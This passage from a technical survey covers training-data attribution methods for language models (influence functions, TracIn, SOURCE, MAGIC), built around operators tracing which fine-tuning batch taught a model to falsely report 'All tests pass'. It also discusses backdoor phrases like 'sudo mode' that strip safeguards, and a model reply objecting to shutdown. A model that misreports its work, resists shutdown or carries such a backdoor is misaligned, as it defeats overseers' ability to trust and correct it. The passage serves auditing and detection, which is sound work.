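Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether influence scores find the right data. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion weights each, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They scored the fine-tuning data with LiSSA, with DataInf (a fast approximation designed for LoRA) and with plain products of gradients. For comparison, they also used a method that needs no training gradients and ranks examples by how closely the model's internal representation of each one resembles its representation of the query.

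In the first test, they mixed 20 harmful instructions and answers with harmless ones and looked for the harmful examples behind a harmful reply. In the second, the aim was to match a query to training examples of the same class, such as sentences expressing the same emotion. The third involved backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that make a model drop its safeguards, and the aim was to find training examples with the same phrase. For Llama 2, this is how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind:

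| Test | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same grammatical transformation | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Same backdoor phrase, one in use | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
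| Same backdoor phrase, five in use | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

The decline in the first three rows suggests that batch 37, which makes up 0.5% of the log, will be hard to find. The harmful-data test is the most convincing of the three because Li and colleagues confirmed the cause. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on the mixture. In the class test, Li and colleagues assumed that examples of the same class matter most, which is plausible but not certain.

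Representation similarity did less well further down the list. With Mistral and 8% harmful data, its top result was right 96% of the time, but it put only 16% of the harmful examples near the top. The influence methods did worse, at 10 or 11%. Representation similarity also measures resemblance rather than cause.

#### Why the methods failed

Li and colleagues give three explanations, of uneven strength. They argue first that the damping λ outweighs the curvature. The Hessian H of a LoRA-tuned model is flat in nearly all directions, so they say (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ and multiplying by it merely rescales the gradients. This fits the nearly identical results they got from LiSSA and from plain gradient products. But the approximation holds only in directions where damping is much larger than the curvature, and training gradients tend to lie in the steeper directions. In a direction with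 a curvature of 4 and damping of 0.1, for example, the correct multiplier is 1/4.1, or about 0.24, whereas I/λ gives 10. The matching results may therefore reflect the damping in these experiments more than a general defect in influence scores.

Their second explanation is that nobody can say when fine-tuning has converged. The influence methods' accuracy rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, while representation similarity stayed highly accurate. This agrees with what Bae and colleagues found about unfinished training.

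The third explanation, which Li and colleagues consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions measure changes in weights, which need not correspond to changes in behavior. As evidence, they report that fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved the weights equally far, by 0.13, though only the harmful data removed the safeguards. But an influence score multiplies the shift by the query gradient, so it depends on the shift's direction as well as its length. Two shifts of equal length can therefore have very different scores, so the observation, though correct, does not explain the failures.

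#### What a different setup changes

Li and colleagues used the methods with their default settings, which average over all layers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested whether that choice matters. They added mislabeled examples to standard language tasks, fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion weights, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, and retrained. They repeated each setup with ten seeds. Scores from the middle attention layers worked better than those from the first layers, which earlier research had recommended. Ranking the examples separately for each layer and then combining the rankings often worked better than averaging the scores, because a few very large values could no longer dominate.

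Some of the poor results probably come from how researchers combine the influence scores. But Vitel and Chhabra did not rerun the tests for harmful data or backdoors, which may be harder to find than mislabeled examples.

### Recovering a property of known origin

Testing an attribution method requires knowing where a behavior came from. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, established this by retraining. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on the full corpus and another on only the sentences without that property. If only the first model learned the property, it must have learned it from the removed sentences. They then checked whether influence scores computed on the first model pointed to those sentences.

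They used GPT-2 models, a small and by now old design, and trained them on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of the four grammatical properties came with pairs of sentences, one correct and one not:

- *there* with a quantifier: "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars"
- reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself" but not "The boy hurt herself"
- question word order: "Which girls ran?" but not "Which ran girls?"
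- words that need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore" but not "I'm playing anymore"

Removing the relevant sentences had a large effect in most cases. For the words that need a negation, accuracy on the pairs fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. The exception was *there*, which the larger models mostly learned anyway, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences.

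For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed the sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland, along with many that mention only one. This had much less effect. In the general corpus, 601 facts had enough supporting sentences to test, and the share the model knew fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%. For Wikipedia, with 3,221 such facts, it fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. The attribution test used only the facts that the full model knew and the filtered one did not, 52 from the general corpus and 261 from Wikipedia.

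Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods. GradSim multiplies the gradients directly, TrackStar estimates curvature from compressed gradients, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without its final correction. They left out methods that follow training step by step, such as MAGIC, because these scale poorly to many queries. They used each method to score five million sentences, plus the supporting sentences for the fact in question. They ranked sentences by their influence on the correct member of the pair minus their influence on the incorrect one, which cancels whatever the two members have in common.

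Precision in the top ten is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the property. For the 5.6-billion-token model, the best method's precision was 86% for *there*, at most 51% for question word order and for words that need a negation, and only 30% for reflexives. For facts, the best results were 35% in the general corpus and 26% in Wikipedia.

#### Comparison with word matching

BM25, a standard keyword search formula, did better in some cases. It scores a text by how many of the query's words appear in it, giving rare words more weight. For reflexives, all ten of its top sentences were correct, presumably because the two members of a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun. It matched the best influence method on question word order and did worse on the rest.

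BM25's poor result on facts is partly an artifact of the comparison. When the pair is "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", subtracting one score from the other leaves only "France" and "Germany" to search for. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite work by Akyürek and colleagues (2022) and Chang and colleagues (2025) in which BM25 beat gradient-based attribution at finding texts that state a fact. Anyone tracing a behavior with recognizable wording should probably search the log for that wording first. A search for "All tests pass" takes almost no compute, although it would also return every honest report that uses the phrase.

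#### How bad a precision of 30% is

Precision of 30 or 35% is far better than chance, because a fact might have only ten supporting sentences among more than five million. A weak ranking could also help in the search for batch 37. If the top ten examples came from batches at random, an average of 0.05 would come from batch 37, so finding three would be a strong clue. It is uncertain whether a method would find three, given how badly the methods of Li and colleagues did when the harmful share was small.

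The operators would also benefit from comparing two replies, as Sindlinger and colleagues did. For example, they could measure the log-probability of "All tests pass" minus that of "I have not run the tests". In that study, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the right training data for reflexives and for words that need a negation.

### Influential sentences without the property

The remaining sentences in the top ten were mostly not random. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" ranked high, and it contains related evidence about how pronouns refer back. For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Some hits looked like side effects of the method. About 22% were verbless fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23". Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling all gradients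 to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight.

Their test can't show whether such sentences helped the model learn the property or ranked high by mistake. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removed sentences of this kind and retrained. They trained five models of 67 million weights each on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, starting each model from different weights. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used EK-FAC to rank all the sentences, set aside those that contained the phenomenon directly, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Altogether they trained 270 models with part of the data missing.

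Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, for all 15 phenomena and all five starting points. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing sentences chosen by BM25. Removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3. Dai and colleagues computed the scores with one set of sentence pairs and measured accuracy on another, so the result doesn't depend on the particular pairs used for scoring.

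This is the best evidence that influence scores pick out data that matters and that a person would not have thought to look for. It also suggests that a precision of 30% understates how well a method works, since some of the other 70% may also have contributed to the behavior. But the evidence is about large groups. The 60,000 sentences are 2.5% of the corpus, five times the share of one batch in 200, and many of them may have had no effect. Dai and colleagues caution that the scores do not predict the size of a removal's effect. The largest drops tended to be on phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place.

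### Larger models

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied EK-FAC to two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked five million documents from the pretraining data by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 math problems. They found the correct answer in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one.

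These figures understate how reliable influence scores are. The five million documents were a sample, which probably left out some of the documents that taught the models a fact. Half of the questions were deliberately ones the models had answered wrongly, and a document with the right answer may not have influenced a wrong one. The larger model was also asked more obscure questions, such as what year a particular library opened. An operator with a complete log of 20,000 examples would at least not have the problem of missing documents.

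For the math problems, the top documents included explanations of the method but almost never the answers. For problems about finding the slope of a line, documents showing how to do this in code or formulas were in the top 100 for 16 of 20 problems with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. Documents influential for one problem also tended to be influential for others of the same type. If false test reports arise in a similar way, the training examples responsible may share a way of acting rather than any wording, so a keyword search could miss them.

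Grosse and colleagues found a related change as models got larger. They asked which texts influenced a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were otherwise irrelevant. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top texts included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew must leave its computer behind, and one about a man dying of thirst in a desert. A text still had substantial influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the reply. This sensitivity to word order may reflect how the models learn rather than a fault in the scores.

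Ruis and colleagues also removed fine-tuning documents according to their influence and retrained a 7-billion-weight model. Its accuracy dropped significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random or by gradient similarity. This contradicts the suggestion by Li and colleagues that curvature adds nothing, at least for EK-FAC.

### Where the errors come from

#### Approximated curvature

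Better approximations of the Hessian bring the scores only a little closer to the results of retraining. Basu and colleagues found that the exact Hessian gave only slightly better estimates than an approximate one in the iris network, though the difference grew with depth. In most of the networks Bae and colleagues tested, the errors from linearizing and inexact solving were at least ten times smaller than the gaps.

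Curvature affects which examples rank highest in language models. In tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC was best on all four grammatical properties, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim, which ignores curvature, was weakest throughout. They also mention fine-tuning experiments by others in which ignoring curvature often worked as well as EK-FAC.

#### Weights that have not converged

For the small language model that Bae and colleagues trained, unfinished training was the largest source of mismatch between influence scores and the effect of retraining. They had stopped after ten passes through the data because the model began to overfit, so training to convergence was not a sensible remedy. More damping isn't a good remedy either, because although it makes the inverse Hessian easier to compute and the linear approximation more accurate, it also moves the quantity being estimated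 further from the effect of retraining.

#### Random seeds

Seeds affect the tests as well as the scores. Sindlinger and colleagues trained with only one seed, and their full and filtered models saw the data in different orders. In the general corpus, the net loss of 3.7 percentage points is about 22 facts, but 52 facts went from known to unknown. If both figures were counted in the same way, about 30 facts must have gone from unknown to known. They attribute such gains to the removal of competing answers, such as "Warsaw" when the model has to choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. The different data order may explain some of the gains, and if so, some of the 52 losses are probably due to chance too.

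Dai and colleagues repeated the whole experiment from five sets of starting weights, keeping the data in the same order. Their result held for all five, so the value of the top-ranked group was not due to one particular set of starting weights.

#### Effects that belong to groups

A batch's influence score is the sum of its examples' scores, so it ignores how the effect of removing one example depends on which others are removed with it. Suppose the one-weight model trains on eight 0s and two 10s, so that *w* ends at 2. Removing one 10 lowers *w* by 0.89, and removing both lowers it by 2, more than twice as much. The influence formula predicts 0.8 and 1.6. In a neural network, the effect of removing a batch can differ far more from the sum of the individual effects, because removing one of many redundant examples changes almost nothing.

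Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more training data, and that the gap between retraining from scratch and retraining from the trained weights also grew. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) addresses such group errors directly, but it uses the proximal Bregman response as its reference instead of retraining.

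## Following a batch's effect through later updates

The penalty in the two-stage formula is a guess at how strongly later training preserves an earlier change. The operators do not need to guess, because their log records every optimizer step after batch 37, including its minibatch and learning rate. Unrolling uses this log to compute how each later step altered a small change in the weights, up to the final model. It keeps the later batches as recorded, so the result estimates the fixed-log counterfactual.

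### The product of the later steps

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) compares two runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Both use the same initial weights, minibatches and learning rates, except that one run omits a single example, z. The paper defines the SGD-influence of z as the difference between the two runs' weights. This difference is defined at every step, so training need not have converged.

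The runs are identical until step s, the first step that uses z. In a minibatch of B examples, z contributes −(ηₛ/B) ∇L(z, θₛ) to that step, where θₛ denotes the weights just before it. This contribution is therefore the difference Δ between the runs immediately after the step.

At the next step, both runs train on the same minibatch but from slightly different weights, so their gradients also differ. For a small Δ, the gradients differ by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that minibatch. Each run subtracts η times its own gradient, and the difference between the runs becomes

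Δ_new = Δ − ηHΔ = (I − ηH) Δ

Every later step multiplies the difference by another such factor. After T steps in total, the effect of z on the final weights is

Δ_final ≈ −(ηₛ/B) (I − η_T H_T) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₛ)

Multiplying this by the query gradient at the final weights gives the effect on the measurement. If the program used z several times, the total effect is the sum of the effects of each use.

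The one-weight loss ½(*w* − *z*)² has curvature 1 everywhere. Suppose one run is at *w* = 2 and the other at *w* = 1, and both take a step on the data point *z* = 5 with a learning rate of 0.1. They move to 2.3 and 1.4, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.9, which is 1 − 0.1 × 1. After ten such steps it is 0.35, and after a hundred it is 0.00003. The formula is exact here because the curvature never changes. In a neural network the curvature depends on the weights, so the formula is accurate only for small differences.

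Hara and colleagues score every example in the log for one query in a single backward pass, because computing the product separately for each of 20,000 examples would be slow. They start from the query gradient, *u*. At each step, they multiply *u* by the gradient of every example in the minibatch to get those examples' scores, then replace *u* with *u* − ηH*u* and move to the previous step. Computing H*u* takes only a few times as long as computing a gradient and does not require forming H.

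The backward pass requires the weights from every step. In the running example, these are 20,000 copies of 7 billion weights, or about 280 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Hara and colleagues tested their estimates on a much smaller scale, using training sets of 200 examples, where they could rerun training without each example in turn. They report that the method identified the influential examples accurately. Their theoretical guarantee is weak for neural networks because the bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

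As far as Bae and colleagues knew in 2024, nobody had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 weights. For larger models, researchers had unrolled only the last pass through the data, which leaves out updates from earlier passes, such as the one on batch 37.

### TracIn leaves the product out

Garima, Liu and colleagues proposed a simpler method, TracIn, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Each training step on an example changes the loss on the query, and TracIn credits that change to the example. If every step uses a single example, the credits add up exactly to the total change in loss over training. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), contrasts TracIn, which keeps the training set fixed and tracks how the loss changes during training, with methods that estimate how the model would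 differ if the training set were different.

Measuring the change at every step would require knowing the query before training began. TracIn therefore estimates it from gradients. In the notation used here, the score of z is the sum, over all the steps s that used it, of

−(ηₛ/B) ∇f(θₛ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₛ)

TracIn omits the product of later steps and computes the query gradient at the weights from step s instead of the final weights. It thus measures a step's immediate effect and treats that effect as permanent. Garima and colleagues knew of a related method that uses a Hessian to trace an example's effect through minibatches that don't contain it, but considered it less relevant to their problem.

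The omission is serious for batches that the model later forgets. The one-weight model described earlier trains on the data point 0 until *w* reaches 0, then on the data point 4 until *w* reaches 4. If *w* starts at 2, the first update lowers it by 2, so TracIn gives −2 as the effect of the first data point, but the true effect on the final *w* is zero. Unrolling gives the correct result because a hundred steps on the second data point multiply the −2 by 0.00003.

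TracIn has an advantage when several batches teach the same thing. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near-identical examples changes almost nothing, even though the examples matter together. If batches 37 and 90 were each enough to teach the false test reports, TracIn would probably give most of the credit to batch 37, because by update 90 the model already predicted such examples well and their gradients were small. This is more useful for finding when the behavior appeared than measuring the effect of removing either batch alone, which would be near zero.

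#### Using saved checkpoints

In practice, TracIn uses gradients from a few saved checkpoints instead of every step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this may make it less accurate. On a small digit classifier, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last checkpoint did. By the end of training, the loss had flattened, so the gradients were small.

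The standard formula sums over all the checkpoints and assumes that the program visits every example once between consecutive checkpoints. That assumption is wrong for the 200 updates, since the program used batch 37 only in update 37. Summing over all 200 checkpoints would estimate the effect of training on the batch in every update. The operators should score each batch only at the checkpoints next to its own update.

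#### Finding wrong labels

Much of the evidence for TracIn comes from searches for mislabeled data. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and ranked the training images by how much each influenced the model's prediction for that same image. Mislabeled images usually rank high because few other images support their labels. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the last layer of the network. TracIn is evidently good at finding unusual examples, but this test did not measure whether it predicts how removing them would change the model.

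### SOURCE approximates the product

Bae and colleagues designed SOURCE to keep the product without storing every step. It divides training into segments and treats the average gradient, the curvature and the learning rate as constant within each. If a segment has K steps, all its factors are then the same, and

(I − ηH)ᴷ ≈ exp(−ηKH)

In a direction with curvature *h*, the right-hand side is e^(−ηK*h*). With a learning rate of η = 0.01, K = 100 steps and a curvature of *h* = 1, the exact product is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366 and the exponential is e^(−1) ≈ 0.368. A single exponential can therefore replace the hundred factors, and one or two checkpoints can represent the whole segment.

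An example's own segment needs a slightly different treatment, because some of the segment's steps come before the example and some after. SOURCE averages over the possible positions, which multiplies the example's gradient by

(1 − e^(−ηK*h*)) / *h*

This is nearly 1/*h* for steep directions, as in an ordinary influence function, and levels off at ηK for flat ones. Its shape is close to that of 1/(*h* + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), so SOURCE derives the damping from the training log instead of leaving the choice to the user.

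The penalty α in the multi-stage formula corresponds roughly to 1/(ηK). When ηK and α both equal 1, both formulas give 20% as the fraction of a shift that survives 163 updates where the curvature is 0.01. Where the curvature is 1, the surviving fractions are 10⁻⁷¹ and 10⁻⁴⁹, both practically zero.

#### Tests on two-stage training

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on two image tasks with two-stage training. In one, a small network trained on handwritten digits from RotatedMNIST, first on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, a larger network, ResNet-50, trained on pictures from PACS, first on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then on art paintings. The queries came from the second stage, and the methods had to predict how removing first-stage data would change the final model's answers.

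SOURCE did well on both tasks. Its scores from a single training run typically predicted the results of retraining better than the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs did. TRAK and influence functions were at a disadvantage because they cannot separate the stages, so Bae and colleagues had to pool the data for them. The setup resembles the search for batch 37, but with one later stage instead of 163. The largest model in any of their tests was a version of GPT-2 with 120 million weights, which they fine-tuned in a single stage.

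Another comparison used ordinary one-stage training on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. It included Hydra, a 2021 method that uses the unrolled formula with the Hessians set to zero, so every factor in the product becomes 1.

| Method | Treatment of later steps | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | ignores them | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | ignores them | 0.20 | 0.21 |
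| Influence function | assumes training reached an optimum | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | approximates the product | 0.46 | 0.53 |

SOURCE did far better than Hydra, even though it uses only six checkpoints and Hydra uses the weights from every step. Ignoring curvature, as Hydra does, seems to hurt much more than skipping checkpoints. Even so, a correlation of 0.46 is modest for such a small network.

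#### Applying it to 200 updates

The simplest choice would be one segment per update. Since the operators know the full change that update 37 made, they can estimate the effect of the whole batch as

∇f(θ₂₀₀)ᵀ S₂₀₀ S₁₉₉ … S₃₈ (θ₃₇ − θ₃₆)

where Sⱼ is the exponential for update *j*. This is the expression from the penalty formula with a better-founded factor for each update, but nobody has tested it on a sequence this long.

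Longer segments would save work but lose detail. If one segment covered updates 21 to 40, SOURCE would treat the examples from batch 37 as if they could have appeared anywhere in those 20 updates. It would also estimate an average over possible orders, while the operators want to know about the one that produced θ₂₀₀.

### How a batch's effect fades

The exponential formula gives a rough estimate of how much of update 37 remains in the final model. If each update takes 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, then ηK = 1. In a direction where every later batch has curvature *h*, a shift shrinks to e^(−*nh*) of its original size after *n* updates.

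| Curvature | Batch 190, after 10 later updates | Batch 37, after 163 later updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻⁷¹ |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.00000008 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.98 |

The effect of batch 37 has vanished in the steep directions but is almost intact in the flattest ones, so the batch's age alone is a poor guide to its influence.

How much this matters for the false test reports depends on which directions the measurement responds to. Suppose that the parts of update 37 with curvature 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 would have added 1.0, 1.0 and 3.9 to the log-probability of "All tests pass" if later updates had not changed them, for a total of 5.9. After the later updates, they add 0, 0.2 and 3.8, which sum to the effect of 4.0 that retraining showed. The total had already fallen to 4.8 after the first ten of those updates. Another batch might also have started at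 5.9, but entirely in the steep direction, with curvature 1, and it would now have no effect. A method without the product would give both batches the same score.

In reality, the curvature in a given direction differs from batch to batch, and the share of the shift that survives depends on the sum of the curvatures across the later batches. A direction might be flat for 162 of those batches and have a curvature of 5 in the other one, which would remove 99.3% of the shift. If the later batches rarely involve software tests, what batch 37 taught the model about reporting them will probably last, but a single later batch with many honest test reports might remove most of it.

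A shift can also grow where the curvature is negative. At a curvature of −0.01, it would be five times its original size after 163 updates. SOURCE cannot predict this growth because it uses EK-FAC, which approximates a matrix that has no negative curvature. Bae and colleagues see this as an advantage, since negative values can make the calculation unstable, but it also means SOURCE will underestimate the effect of any batch whose effect later training amplified.

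These figures are for plain gradient descent. Adam scales the step separately for each weight, and Bae and colleagues give a version of the formula that scales the curvature in the same way. A batch's effect along a direction with a small second derivative can still fade quickly if Adam takes large steps in that direction.

### MAGIC replays training backward

MAGIC computes the derivatives without these approximations. Ilyas and Engstrom start from the final model and carry the derivative of the measurement back through every optimizer step, adding up each example's contribution. For plain gradient descent, this is essentially the backward pass of Hara and colleagues. MAGIC also handles optimizers such as Adam, where the derivative has to track the running averages as well as the weights, because changing an average also changes later steps.

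*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm, REPLAY, that solves the memory problem by recomputing most of the intermediate states instead of storing them. REPLAY divides the run into *k* segments and saves only the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, divides it into *k* smaller segments in the same way, and repeats this with the last of those until it has *k* consecutive steps in memory. After carrying the derivative back through those steps, it deletes them and reruns the group before.

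For 20,000 steps and *k* = 28, three levels of division are enough, because 28³ is 21,952. The program goes through training about four times and stores up to 84 states at once. With Adam, one state of a 7-billion-weight model takes 84 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so the stored states need about 7 terabytes, compared with about 1,700 terabytes for storing the state at every step.

If the operators saved a full checkpoint after each update, those checkpoints provide a suitable first division of the training run. They can rerun the 100 steps of update 200 from checkpoint 199, carry the derivative back through them, and then do the same for update 199. The rerun has to reproduce the original steps exactly, so it must use the same data order and all the same random choices.

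#### The need for smooth training

An exact derivative describes an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, while removal takes the weight from 1 to 0. The derivative predicts the effect of removal well only if the outcome changes smoothly in between, which it often does not. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training setups, many of the derivatives were infinite, and they were generally useless for improving the training data.

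They therefore looked for setups in which doubling a small change to the data roughly doubles the change to the model. To test a setup, they trained on the original data, on data with a small random change, and on data with twice that change, then checked whether the weights kept moving in the same direction. An image network became smoother in this sense when they made it wider, moved its normalization layers ahead of the nonlinear ones and scaled down its final output. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones.

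For language models, Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside the square root by which Adam divides each step, which keeps the derivative from becoming very large when the average squared gradient is close to zero. They also found that a few hundred steps of pretraining were enough to make the rest of training smooth. This helps in the running example, whose 200 updates start from a pretrained model, but exact derivatives can still become useless over a long run. If the original updates were not smooth, the operators cannot make them smooth afterwards. Rerunning the log with smoother settings would produce a different model, and the scores would apply to that model instead of θ₂₀₀.

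#### Results when 1% of the data is missing

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with all random choices fixed, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. For ResNet-9, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 with 1% of the data removed, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. They also used LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, on about 300,000 instructions and answers. MAGIC scored 0.97 on this model, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance.

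MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes correctly, which an LDS does not measure. An auditor could therefore read a score of 4.0 for batch 37 as an expected change of about 4.0 in the log-probability. TRAK and EK-FAC got the order of magnitude wrong. A test on a single run puts TRAK at a disadvantage, but the difference in accuracy is very large.

MAGIC became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. Batch 37 is small enough to avoid this problem, at 0.5% of the log, but its many similar examples might still make MAGIC's estimate less accurate. MAGIC adds up the examples' separate effects, as an influence function does, and the tests removed random examples. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, warns that random removals may not represent the removal of many closely related examples.

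MAGIC took three to five times as long to attribute one measurement as the model took to train. At SEAL's speed, the 200 updates would take about two hours, and MAGIC would need 5 to 13 hours to score all 20,000 examples. Retraining without each batch in turn would take seven to ten days. For a single query on CIFAR-10, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, but their computing time hardly increases with more queries, while MAGIC needs another replay for each one.

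### Many queries, or queries not yet known

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces the number of replays by combining queries. A replay is linear in the query gradient it starts from, so starting it from the sum of two query gradients gives the sum of the two queries' scores for every training example.

They run each replay on a different weighted combination of queries, then approximate each query's scores by the closest match they can build from the combined results. Finding that match takes one more pass through training per replay, this time forward. They offer two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE minimizes the total error over all the scores, so queries with large scores count for more. SPELL gives every query equal importance and predicts the results of retraining better.

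They tested both on ResNet-9 and on a language model with 92 million weights, which they fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories. With 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, these were the average LDS values for SPELL and for full MAGIC:

| Replays | ResNet-9 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (SPELL) | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 (SPELL) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat random combinations, which scored 0.25 and 0.32 with 50 replays. But with a tenth of the replays, SPELL reached less than 40% of full MAGIC's score, so it is worthwhile mainly when the full calculation is infeasible.

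The operators may not need a separate score for each prompt. If they have 500 prompts that all test for false reports, they can average the 500 measurements and attribute the average with a single replay, just as accurately as any other single measurement. They would need separate scores only to answer a question such as whether different kinds of false report came from different batches.

A backward pass cannot begin until someone has chosen a measurement, so each newly discovered behavior requires another replay. Gunn proposes doing most of the computation during training instead. The program varies the weights of all the training examples together in many random directions and stores how the model would respond to each. Gunn calls these stored results sketches. When a behavior is discovered months later, the operators can combine the sketches to predict what any measurement would be if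 any small set of examples were removed.

The sketches include second-order and higher effects, so the predicted effect of a group can differ from the sum of its members' effects. Gunn argues that additive methods have an error that more computation cannot reduce, whereas using more sketches makes these predictions more accurate. The number of sketches needed grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes about four times as much computation and storage.

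Gunn's proof assumes that the higher-order effects of changing the data shrink quickly, a property called stability. Gunn has checked this only in a few experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model. The operators would also have to decide before the first update to make the sketches, or be able to rerun the whole log exactly.

### What the operators need to have saved

Every method needs the text of the batches. Beyond that, the requirements differ:

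| Method | Weights | Optimizer state | Data order | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | final model | none | none | none |
| TracIn | a checkpoint near each update | none | which update used each batch | one per update |
| SOURCE | one or more checkpoints per segment | Adam's scaling of the steps | which segment used each example | average per segment, with the number of steps |
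| SGD-influence | every step | none, for plain gradient descent | exact | every step |
| MAGIC | starting weights | starting state | exact, with all other random choices | every step |

MAGIC doesn't require later checkpoints, but saving them reduces how much training must be repeated. A checkpoint between updates must contain the weights, plus the optimizer state if the next update continues from it.

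TracIn can work when some of the training record is missing. In the CIFAR-10 test, Garima and colleagues got similar results when they ignored the learning rates and weighted all the checkpoints equally. MAGIC needs the complete record, because a rerun with a different shuffle follows a different trajectory. The order of the examples, the learning rates and the random seeds would fit in a file of a few megabytes, while a single full checkpoint of the model takes 84 gigabytes.

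## Why the estimates get worse as updates accumulate

Later updates may overwrite most of what the model learned from a batch, in which case a small score for that batch is correct. But a score can also be wrong when the effect remains. In the running example, removing batch 37 lowers the log-probability of "All tests pass" by 4.0, so an estimate of 0.1, 40 or −3 would mislead the operators. Such errors tend to grow with the number of training steps between a batch and the final model. In experiments from 2026, they became serious within a few hundred steps.

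### Formulas built for the wrong optimizer

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) traces the errors of unrolling methods to three sources. First, the formula may not match the training program, for instance because it assumes a different optimizer. Second, even a matching formula is approximate, because it treats the effect of removing an example as proportional to a derivative. Third, computers round their results, sometimes differently from one run to the next, which also affects retraining. Rounding mattered much less than the other two sources in the paper's experiments.

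The worst mismatch was in the optimizer. Hara and colleagues derived SGD-influence for plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, its rule is

θ_new = (1 − ηc) θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

where *m* is a running average of past gradients, *v* a running average of their squares, *c* the rate at which the weights shrink and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one weight's gradient is always 1 and another's is always 0.001. Plain gradient descent moves the first weight a thousand times as far as the second. AdamW moves both equally far, because *m*/√*v* is 1 for each. A formula that assumes plain gradient descent therefore misjudges how far an example moved each weight.

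Removing an example also changes the averages *m* and *v*, which alters later steps. Deng and colleagues' corrected method, AdamW-influence, tracks the changes in both averages as well as in the weights. This takes about three times as much memory and computation as SGD-influence. They made it practical for language models by working with small random subsets of the weights and averaging the scores from ten subsets.

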